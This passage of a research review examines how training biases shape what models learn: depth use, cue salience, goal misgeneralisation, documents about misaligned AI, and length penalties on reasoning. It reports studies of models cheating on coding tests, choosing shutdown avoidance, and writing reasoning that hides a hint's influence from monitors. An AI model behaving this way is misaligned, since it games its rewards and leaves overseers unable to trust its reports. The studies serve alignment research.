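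The proportions changed little with model size, problem difficulty or training for long written reasoning. But the measures are unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one small reasoning model, a logit-lens measure gave an effective depth of 1 layer on school mathematics and 24 on competition problems.

### Several hops in one pass

Multi-hop questions require combining several facts. Csordás and colleagues found that about the same layers mattered however many hops a question had, although one might expect longer chains to need more layers when a model answers without writing intermediate steps.

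Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found a partly different result using stories about family relations. Each story had 2 to 10 hops and a one-token answer, so the model had to produce the answer in a single forward pass. In some of the larger models, plausible answers emerged several layers earlier for stories with few hops than for stories with many. Smaller models showed little difference. After fine-tuning on the task, models adapted their use of depth more clearly, especially when the fine-tuning did not also have to preserve their general language ability.

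Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over tokens. Csordás and colleagues sampled positions throughout the answer, while Curth and colleagues looked only at the token that required the reasoning. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token of a multi-token factual answer needs more depth than the rest, so an average over all the tokens could hide the deepest computation.

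### Why later layers might do less

Gradient flow is one candidate. According to *The Depth Delusion* (2026), gradients in a transformer with D layers weaken on their way back to layer ℓ by a factor of about

$$e^{-(D-\ell)/\tau}$$

where τ grows with the logarithm of the network's width. The earliest layers would then learn least. This does not fit the language-model studies well, because the layers they find weak are mostly in the second half.

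The growth of the residual stream fits the evidence better. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Their sum has length 2 after four layers and length 10 after 100, so the fifth layer changes it by half its length and the 101st by a tenth. Csordás and colleagues point out that training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay discourages this.

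Later layers may also be useful without building on one another. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, used about 200 data points from earlier training runs to estimate how much of a language model's loss depends on depth. That part fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They conclude that most layers make similar corrections whose errors partly cancel, as when repeated measurements of one quantity are averaged. Averaging lowers the loss, so reward pressure can explain why training uses extra layers for it, but not why training doesn't use them for longer computations instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that the residual design is responsible, while *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes the averaging to nonlinear attention.

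The training objective also affects how networks use depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and all of them used more depth for later steps of a computation. The effect was stronger when the models were not trained to predict the question, whose wording is largely unpredictable. Llama mostly kept its old pattern after fine-tuning. Training a model to predict every word of ordinary text may therefore leave less depth for reasoning.

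### Unused or unnecessary?

When researchers can remove a layer without harming performance, the reason may be a bias against depth or an easy task. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on a general knowledge test, but the model got worse at mathematics.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* includes a more controlled comparison of three-layer and five-layer networks, each with about 6.3 million parameters, trained to track the symmetries of a square. Over the first 100 positions, the three-layer networks were 35% to 40% accurate and the five-layer networks were 78% to 88% accurate. Training used the extra layers when the score depended on them, so any bias against depth was too weak to prevent this.

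Tests can also overstate how much depth a network uses. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that stopping one looped language model after one loop instead of eight raised its loss by 1.43 nats (units of log-probability). Most of this increase came from side effects, such as a final readout not calibrated for early stopping. The additional computation within a loop contributed almost nothing. However, that model was undertrained, and another model trained with varying numbers of loops behaved very differently.

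### A price on internal computation

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every layer, so stopping early earns nothing. Some designs allow early stopping and charge for continuing. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, a recurrent network computes a halting score after each internal step, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \tau P$$

where L is the ordinary loss, P is roughly the number of steps and τ is the price of a step. If one more step would lower the loss by 0.02, taking it pays at a price of 0.01 but not at 0.03. This is reward pressure towards speed, and it acts inside the network rather than on the length of its written output. PonderNet, a 2021 design by Andrea Banino and colleagues, instead penalises departures from a chosen distribution of stopping times, so it can discourage stopping too early as well as too late.

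Other designs control depth without penalizing it. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) describes one that sends only selected tokens through a layer and another that uses fewer layers as the output gets longer. The paper's own model gives some tokens extra loops.

Karthik, Liza and colleagues, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, want to use a price on depth to move reasoning out of the hidden layers and into readable text. They gave a 28-layer language model exits at every fifth layer and proposed a reward of the form

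$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bar d - \beta K$$

Here d̄ is the average layer at which the model exits, K measures how far its word choices have moved from the original model's, and λ and β set the size of each penalty.

They have not yet published results for different values of λ. An earlier stage of training taught the model to exit at an intermediate layer when that layer's prediction was already close to the final one. They did vary a setting in this stage, and lower values of that setting encouraged earlier exits. Another language model then graded the coherence of answers to 50 mathematics problems.

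| Setting | Tokens exiting early | Layers saved | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 5.3% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |

Skipping even the last few layers was difficult. At a setting of 1, nearly half the tokens exited early, but mostly between layers 20 and 25, which saved little computation. Saving 22.4% of the layers made the answers almost incoherent. The setting changed the examples that the model imitated rather than its reward, so these figures show how losing depth affects the answers but not how reinforcement learning would respond to a penalty on depth. Karthik and colleagues also warn that a model under such pressure might settle on an answer in its first layers and then write filler that resembles reasoning. They plan to test for this by replacing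 parts of the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

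## Experiments on which of several cues a network learns

Researchers typically train a network on examples where two cues both predict the label, then test it on examples where the cues predict different labels. They can manipulate salience more easily than depth, because they can make a cue larger or more common in the training data without changing the rule that links it to the label.

### Measuring salience

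In the earlier example of French complaints and English praise, language and tone have the same predictivity, meaning that they give the right label equally often in the training data. To compare their salience, a researcher could record the model's internal state as it reads each letter, before any training on the task. The researcher would then train two linear readouts, each a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, to predict the language and the tone. If the language readout is right 99% of the time and the tone readout 80%, language is easier to extract. The letters would have to include both tones in each language, or each readout could succeed by using the wrong cue.

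Another measure is how frequently something appears in pretraining text or in the model's own attempts. Frequency suits motives and strategies, because a model may have learned a lot about a strategy but rarely try it.

Salience also differs from simplicity. "The object is red" and "the background is red" are equally long rules, but the background's color is usually more salient because the background fills more of the photograph.

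A measure of a cue's availability also has to be independent of how well the cue predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading cue rose when that cue predicted the label better. A high score on such a measure may show only that the cue was predictive. Testing the network before it is trained on the task avoids this problem.

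### Easy cues against reliable ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that each combined a shape, a texture and a colour. Even in untrained image classifiers, a linear readout could extract all three features better than chance, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. Networks that could use colour or shape mainly represented colour, and those that could use shape or texture mainly represented shape. The other feature sometimes became harder to read out than before training.

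In another of their experiments, a small network received 32 bits. The first half contained an easy cue that a weighted sum could extract. The second half contained a hard cue, a parity, that needed several layers of processing and gave the right label 90% of the time. The network learned to use the hard cue when the easy one was uninformative. But when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied more on it than on the hard cue, even though the hard cue was more reliable.

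Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger preference. Each of their inputs was a list of numbers. For the simple cue, positive numbers meant one class and negative numbers the other, with enough noise to limit its accuracy to 95%. For each complex cue, the classes alternated in seven bands along the number line, but the cue predicted the label perfectly. To test whether a trained network used a cue, the researchers shuffled that cue's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to about 50%, or chance, which showed that the networks had ignored all the complex cues. When the researchers removed the simple cue and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy.

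These networks got 98% to 99.9% of their training examples right, although the simple cue alone could account for only 95% of them, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Once a network can memorise the exceptions, reward pressure towards the reliable cue almost disappears, because a cue that works better on new data does not necessarily earn a higher training score.

The usual loss for such tasks makes this worse. Each example pushes the network towards the right answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. If an easy cue has raised p from 50% to 99%, the push is 50 times weaker, which leaves little for learning another cue. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues called this effect "gradient starvation" in 2021. It is a training bias because it depends on which cue the network learns first.

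### Making a cue larger without making it simpler

In both of these studies, the easy cue was also the simpler one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two properties by changing only a cue's size. They built each input from two hidden numbers:

$$x=a_s z_s w_s+a_c z_c w_c$$

The sign of each cue z predicts the label with a chosen accuracy, w is a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and a sets how strongly the cue appears in the input. Raising a_s makes the cue z_s more available without changing its predictivity or the form of the rule.

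When two cues both carry information, the best possible classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's bias as how much more it relied on the more available cue than that classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias, while networks without non-linear steps had very little.

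The researchers also used several approximations to derive a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The rule predicts that the network will be biased towards the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's size and μ is a measure of its predictivity, equal to 1.28 for a cue with 90% accuracy and 1.04 for one with 85%. The bias should therefore favour the less accurate cue once it is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other. The rule predicts only the direction of the bias, which could be very small near that ratio.

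This design keeps the length of the rule constant, but not every kind of simplicity. A cue 64 times as large needs weights only 1/64 as large to have the same effect, so a preference for small weights would also favour the larger cue.

Availability also matters in more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of bird against different backgrounds. The bird predicted the label with 99% accuracy, yet the classifier relied on the background more than the best possible classifier would. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels.

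### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents make similar choices between goals. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

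In the training levels, the coin had always stood beside a wall, so the agent could have learned to reach the wall instead of learning to go right. The researchers replaced this wall with one that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it carried on to the right. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which suggests that two parts of the agent had learned different cues from the same reward.

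In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This matches the preference for colour over shape in Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers, although nobody measured which feature was easier to decode from the maze agent before training.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. An agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have lost at most about 2% of its total reward, so even weak reward pressure against the wrong goal was effective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then learned to find coins anywhere.

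CoinRun is good evidence that reward can leave a goal undetermined. It is weak evidence for a salience prior in particular, because going right is also a shorter rule than finding a coin and may be easier to learn in small steps.

### Documents about how an AI behaves

Language models learn about possible motives from text long before developers reward them for anything. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They filtered out most of this text for one model. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often it chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had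 written the artificial documents to match only some of these scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text tests the effect of frequency more cleanly than adding it, because the added documents describe which action an AI took and why, and so teach an answer as well as making it familiar. Another limitation is that each result comes from a single training run.

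All four models then went through the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, which frequency alone cannot explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

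Timing may matter as well as frequency. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that documents may be more salient if a model learns them last. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the final 10% of pretraining, though this could also mean that a small amount of them is enough.

### Choosing between two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested more directly whether documents can determine which motive a model learns when its fine-tuning data fits two. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and fair turns but never mentions cost. Another described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. After training models on one set or the other,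 they fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the model trained on the profit documents chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning examples, so the difference must come from the documents. Simplicity is unlikely to explain the charter result, because applying the charter takes several steps and "choose the cheapest" is a much shorter rule.

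The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The larger fall for the charter is consistent with a remaining preference for the simpler rule, but most conditions had only one training run. As in CoinRun, a small difference in score overcame a strong preference between solutions that had been equally good.

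After the profit examples, the charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A motive can therefore be prominent in a model's answers to questions about it, but those answers may not predict whether the model will act on it.

The training method also mattered. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

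*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it intends Claude to behave, and on stories about a well-behaved AI. This reduced harmful actions in fictional dilemmas by more than a factor of three. Baines and colleagues found weaker transfer to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules in the charter, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

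Training on documents can also make their topic unnaturally prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, some trained on documents about false facts. Traces of the training topic appeared in the models' internal states even on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed these traces, and Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of ordinary and artificial text.

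### Changing the explanation with a prompt

A developer can also change which explanations fit a rewarded behaviour during training. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour, so the behaviour could come from following the prompt as well as from a general tendency to behave that way. The developer later leaves that prompt out.

In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) trained models to give answers that were both playful and brief. A model whose training prompt asked for brief answers was later almost as playful as one trained with a neutral prompt, but it showed almost none of the added brevity, because the prompt had already accounted for that trait.

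The unwanted behaviour does not necessarily disappear. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious. With ordinary prompts, these models did not show the broad misalignment that training on such code can cause. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it out, and even a request to write insecure code partly did. The models had learned the behaviour but connected it with particular prompts.

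Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared inoculation prompts with documents that were meant to have the same effect. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes served as a control. An inoculation prompt that permitted cheating kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat. (Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in other models.)

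The documents presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. Models trained on them expressed this view and defended it in debate. Yet after these models learned to cheat, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without documents or inoculation. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and misalignment. Documents that connected cheating with specific ethical views did lead models trained on them to express those views, so documents may be better at creating new associations than at replacing old ones.

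### Behaviour that never comes up

Salience can also affect training by changing what a model tries. In supervised learning, each example supplies the right answer, even if the network would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to try the behaviour first. If a behaviour has probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is

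$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

For 100,000 attempts, this gives:

| Chance per attempt | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing will thus probably never be rewarded, however large the reward would be. If it were 100 times as likely, perhaps because it was mentioned in pretraining, it would almost certainly appear.

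One rewarded appearance may not be enough for a network to learn a behaviour. Suppose that each rewarded appearance doubles the behaviour's probability. If that probability starts at one in a million, the average wait is a million attempts for the first appearance, 500,000 for the second, 250,000 for the third and so on, or about two million in total. If it starts at one in 10,000, the total is about 20,000. A starting probability 100 times lower makes learning take 100 times as long. Starting odds mattered much less in the earlier ten-to-one example because it assumed that every solution benefited from every update.

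Jose and Stastny's experiment shows signs of this effect. Some runs without the documents never learned to cheat, even though the prompts contained hints about how to do it, and those runs did not become more misaligned. With the documents, nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 updates. The documents both explained the tricks and presented them favourably, so the experiment does not show which of these made the model try them sooner.

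### Prior or precondition?

In the coding experiment, cheating scored better than honest work, but training could reinforce it only after the model had tried it. Salience therefore partly determined whether reward pressure could act. It still counts as an implicit prior, because it can change which solution the model ends up with without changing any solution's score. This effect should shrink as the model makes more attempts.

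Exploration cannot explain the results for the charter and profit documents in the same way. Both motives recommended the same crew in the ambiguous examples, and supervised fine-tuning supplied that answer whichever motive the model favoured. The documents determined which of two equally scoring motives the model learned, as a training bias does. More examples of the same kind would not make either motive score higher than the other.

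## Experiments that penalise long reasoning

A length penalty acts through the score, unlike the charter and profit documents, because the developer writes a preference for short answers into the reward. It applies to the tokens a model writes, whereas the penalties on internal depth described earlier apply to steps inside the network. Developers use length penalties mainly to save money, but safety researchers worry that the penalties also remove text an overseer needs.

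### The price of a long answer

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models on mathematics problems with this reward:

$$R=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)),\qquad z=\frac{\text{length}-\mu}{s}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts each problem several times, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of its correct attempts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, the rewards are:

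| Attempt | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, average length | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | – | 0 |

Suppose a model can use either a short method or a long one, with lengths one standard deviation below and above the average. The long method earns more only if it is at least about 1.26 times as accurate as the short one (0.892/0.708). If the short method is right 70% of the time, the long one has to be right more than 88% of the time. If the short method is right more than 79% of the time, the long one cannot earn as much even with perfect accuracy.

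Even with the penalty, a correct answer always receives a reward above 0.6, however long it is, so long reasoning is still rewarded when the model can't answer correctly without it. But on problems that the model can usually solve quickly, this reward favours giving up some accuracy for brevity.

The penalty per token changes during training. Because the reward compares each attempt with the model's other correct attempts, shortening all of them equally doesn't raise the reward. Each update favours the shorter attempts, so the average length falls and the next comparison uses the new average. The penalty per token also rises as the lengths become more alike. For an attempt of average length, adding 100 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.01 when s is 1,000 tokens, but by about 0.09 when s is 100.

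A common step in reinforcement learning can make even a tiny penalty powerful. Many methods subtract the average reward for a problem and divide by the standard deviation before updating the model. Suppose every attempt is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The standard deviation is then α/√12, and the shortest attempt gets a rescaled score of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3\approx1.73$$

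The longest attempt gets −1.73. Because α cancels, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.4 when attempts differ only in length. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling with α = 0.05, answers quickly got shorter and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method.

### When a penalty stops the model from reasoning

Other experiments use different length penalties. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the first three designs in this table, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tests the fourth.

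| Design | Rule | Where the pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Cut every attempt off at a fixed length, then grade it | Only on attempts that would exceed the limit |
| L1 | Subtract an amount proportional to the distance from a target length given in the prompt | On attempts that are too long or too short, right or wrong |
| Kimi k1.5 | Add between +0.5 (shortest attempt) and −0.5 (longest), times a weight, but never a bonus for a wrong answer | On long attempts, right or wrong |
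| ALP | Subtract an amount proportional to length times the share of attempts that are correct | Mostly on easy problems |

Whether a length penalty applies to wrong answers matters a great deal early in training. Under the Kimi rule with weight w, the longest attempt earns 1 − w/2 if it is right and −w/2 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, its average reward is p − w/2. A very short wrong answer earns 0, so long reasoning earns more on average only if p is greater than w/2. With w = 1, a model that solves fewer than half of its problems by long reasoning would earn more by writing almost nothing. In Arora and Zanette's reward, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a long attempt with some chance of success always earns more on average than a very short wrong answer.

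*Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these penalties from the start of training. One of its experiments gave these results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 0% | 9 |
| Arora and Zanette's | 35.5% | 1,537 |
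| ThinkPrune | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Short-RL | 48.0% | 1,700 |

Kimi's developers had warned against using their penalty this early, and applied it only after ordinary reinforcement learning. Short-RL, Yuan and colleagues' own design, penalises only correct answers that are more than slightly longer than the shortest correct one, and stops whenever accuracy falls too far below its best level so far.

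The nine-token model shows how a penalty on long reasoning can have the same effect as an architectural limit. Its architecture allows long reasoning, but, as with the rare behaviours in the last section, training cannot reinforce long reasoning that the model never produces.

### Effects on length and accuracy

Arora and Zanette started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length and trained it for only 100 steps at each value of α. The table gives average length in tokens and accuracy on school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and competition problems (AIME 2024).

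| α | School | Harder | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,547; 92.0% | 4,086; 93.2% | 12,837; 56.3% |
| 0 | 1,271; 92.6% | 3,416; 92.7% | 11,800; 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 528; 90.3% | 2,568; 91.0% | 10,802; 53.0% |
| 0.2 | 263; 87.2% | 2,121; 89.1% | 9,410; 52.3% |
| 0.4 | 133; 83.6% | 1,678; 84.4% | 8,798; 49.9% |

At α = 0.4, answers to school problems shrank by 91% and answers to competition problems by 31%. The reward should produce a difference of this kind. On school problems, short answers are right more than 79% of the time, so long ones cannot gain enough accuracy to offset the length penalty. On competition problems, accuracy is low enough that extra reasoning could still offset it. The lost accuracy also looks more like a trade-off favoured by the reward than a failure of training. On the harder problems, 93.2% is only about 10% higher than 84.4% in relative terms, well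 below the 26% in the worked example.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lost accuracy to poor optimisation instead. It reports that, with better training methods, a simple length cut-off shortened answers by more than 70% and achieved higher accuracy than all the earlier methods compared. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different rewards. A cut-off does not penalise tokens below the limit, so within that limit the reward never favours a shorter answer over a more accurate one.

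A moderate length penalty can raise accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with different penalties and strengths, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate answer length. On competition problems, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% when trained without a penalty, which produced answers of more than 12,000 tokens. For a smaller model, however, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalised run or slightly better.

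Nohara and colleagues also looked at the answer each model gave most often. If a model attempts a problem 100 times, gives the right answer 40 times and scatters its other attempts over many different wrong answers, its accuracy is 40% but its most common answer is right. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single attempts fell. A developer who takes a majority vote over many attempts might therefore want longer reasoning than one who uses a single attempt.

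An ordinary reward depends only on accuracy, so it should already favour the reasoning length at which single attempts are most accurate. In some of these runs, training without a length penalty ended at a longer length with lower accuracy. The reward pressure towards the better length was evidently too weak for training to reach it in the time available.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, found that short attempts at a problem were at first correct more often than long ones, but that this advantage shrank as a penalty shortened the answers. They conclude that a penalty first removes redundant text and then starts to remove useful reasoning.

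Their measure has a weakness, because training cut attempts off at 8,192 tokens. An attempt that hits this limit is long and almost certainly wrong, so it makes short attempts look better. As attempts get shorter, fewer hit the limit, so the advantage of short attempts would shrink even if the model had lost no useful reasoning. A difficult start could also make an attempt both long and wrong, without the length causing the error.

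The test scores are more direct evidence that strong penalties cost accuracy. These are Wang and colleagues' averages for an 8-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| Extra reinforcement for the shortest correct attempt | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| Penalty above a fixed length | 4,311 | 67.6% |
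| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 3,967 | 64.4% |

The third row is the method that Wang and colleagues propose, which reinforces short answers that already work, without penalising the rest. Even the run that rewarded only accuracy put some pressure on the model to be brief. Before training, the model's answers to one set of competition problems averaged 12,611 tokens, so many would have hit the token limit and received no reward.

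### Reasoning that earns nothing

Arora and Zanette asked their original model what 1 + 1 is. It wrote more than a page before answering, including passages on binary numbers, Roman numerals, glasses of water and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with α = 0.4, it answered in a few lines.

Rewarding accuracy alone does not discourage a page of reasoning that has no effect on the answer, because the score is the same with or without it. Reinforcement learning also makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Text that once helped a model, or merely accompanied correct answers, can therefore persist when it has no effect on the answer. Researchers sometimes call this vestigial reasoning. The rich-get-richer effect could make it more common if the model already produces wordy attempts more often than brief ones.

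A quirk in Arora and Zanette's software provided a small test of this argument. With α = 0, answers to the harder problems still shrank from 4,086 to 3,416 tokens. They traced this to a widely used software library that divides the loss for each answer by its length. Each token in a correct 1,000-token answer is therefore reinforced twice as strongly as each token in a correct 2,000-token answer, although both answers earn the same reward. When they removed the division, training no longer changed the length of the answers.

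The division is therefore a training bias towards brevity, but it comes from a line of code, not from gradient descent itself. Without it, 100 steps of training showed no sign of a natural speed prior on written reasoning. A weak bias might take more than 100 steps to appear, and the result does not rule out Mallen's suggestion, which concerned chains of computation inside the network.

When two responses would otherwise earn the same reward, a length penalty favours the shorter one. This can discourage sentences that do not help earn the reward but matter to an overseer. For example, if a model copies its answer from a hint, admitting this does not make the answer more correct, so a penalty favours leaving the admission out. But ordinary mathematics problems contain no such hints, so training on them puts no direct pressure on admissions. And if a penalty removes digressions, the remaining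 text may better show how the model reached its answer.

A network still has to write out any steps that a single forward pass cannot replace. In the cup example, a penalty could push a network to write the order of the cups after every 32 shuffles instead of after each one, but the network cannot combine more shuffles than its layers can handle. Token counts and accuracy do not show whether a model has moved its reasoning inside the network in this way or has only stopped repeating itself.

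### Do penalties make reasoning less honest?

In one common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 questions and counted a chain as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor". The share of faithful chains was 62% before training and between 48% and 58% after training with various penalties. For a model without reasoning training, it was 30%.

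Other researchers then tested the same models and reached the opposite conclusion. They repeated the word search, and nearly all their results matched the originals within statistical error. They then asked a language model to judge whether each chain presented its answer as depending on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion but says it will reason independently, its chain passes the word search but fails this stricter test. By the stricter test, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. It also rose in two other models they trained with Arora and Zanette's reward. One of these runs used no penalty, as a control. When the researchers asked the models afterwards whether the hint had influenced the answer, penalised models were more likely to say that it had.

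Short chains may already have been more faithful in the original model, so the penalty could have raised faithfulness just by making them more common. To test this, the researchers applied the original model's faithfulness at each length to the trained model's shorter lengths. For the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained, and they found no convincing explanation for that remainder.

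Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with three models and the first three penalties in the table of designs. A second language model, acting as a monitor, read only the chain of thought and tried to detect whether something in the prompt had changed the answer. The monitor detected flattery of the user's opinions almost as well after training as before, even when the chains were up to 70% shorter. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08.

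The result was different for medical questions that contained misleading remarks, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. The score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but at the shortest setting it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. In one model, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The chains failed in different ways. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor classified the chain as ignoring the remark in 40% of responses, up from 6%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that mentioned the remark as confirmation of a medical argument, and not as the reason for the answer, rose from 11% to 37%.

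The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Arora and Zanette | The later retest | Lewis-Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3,200 mathematics problems | Problems from the same collection | 2,223 competition problems |
| Greatest compression | 59%, on MATH500 | About 85% | About 75%, on prediction tasks |
| Standard | The chain contains a key word | The answer depends on the hint, according to the chain | A monitor detects the influence |
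| Comparison | Model before training | Also training without a penalty | Model before training |
| Result | Fell | Rose | Mostly held, but fell at the shortest setting |

The choice of standard explains why the first two columns disagree, because the same models gave both results. It does not explain the medical result, since a chain that mentions a remark only as confirmation would fail the stricter test too. Compression does not explain everything either, because the retest found that faithfulness rose in heavily compressed models. However, the retest measured compression on mathematics and faithfulness on general knowledge questions, so the chains tested for faithfulness may have shrunk less.

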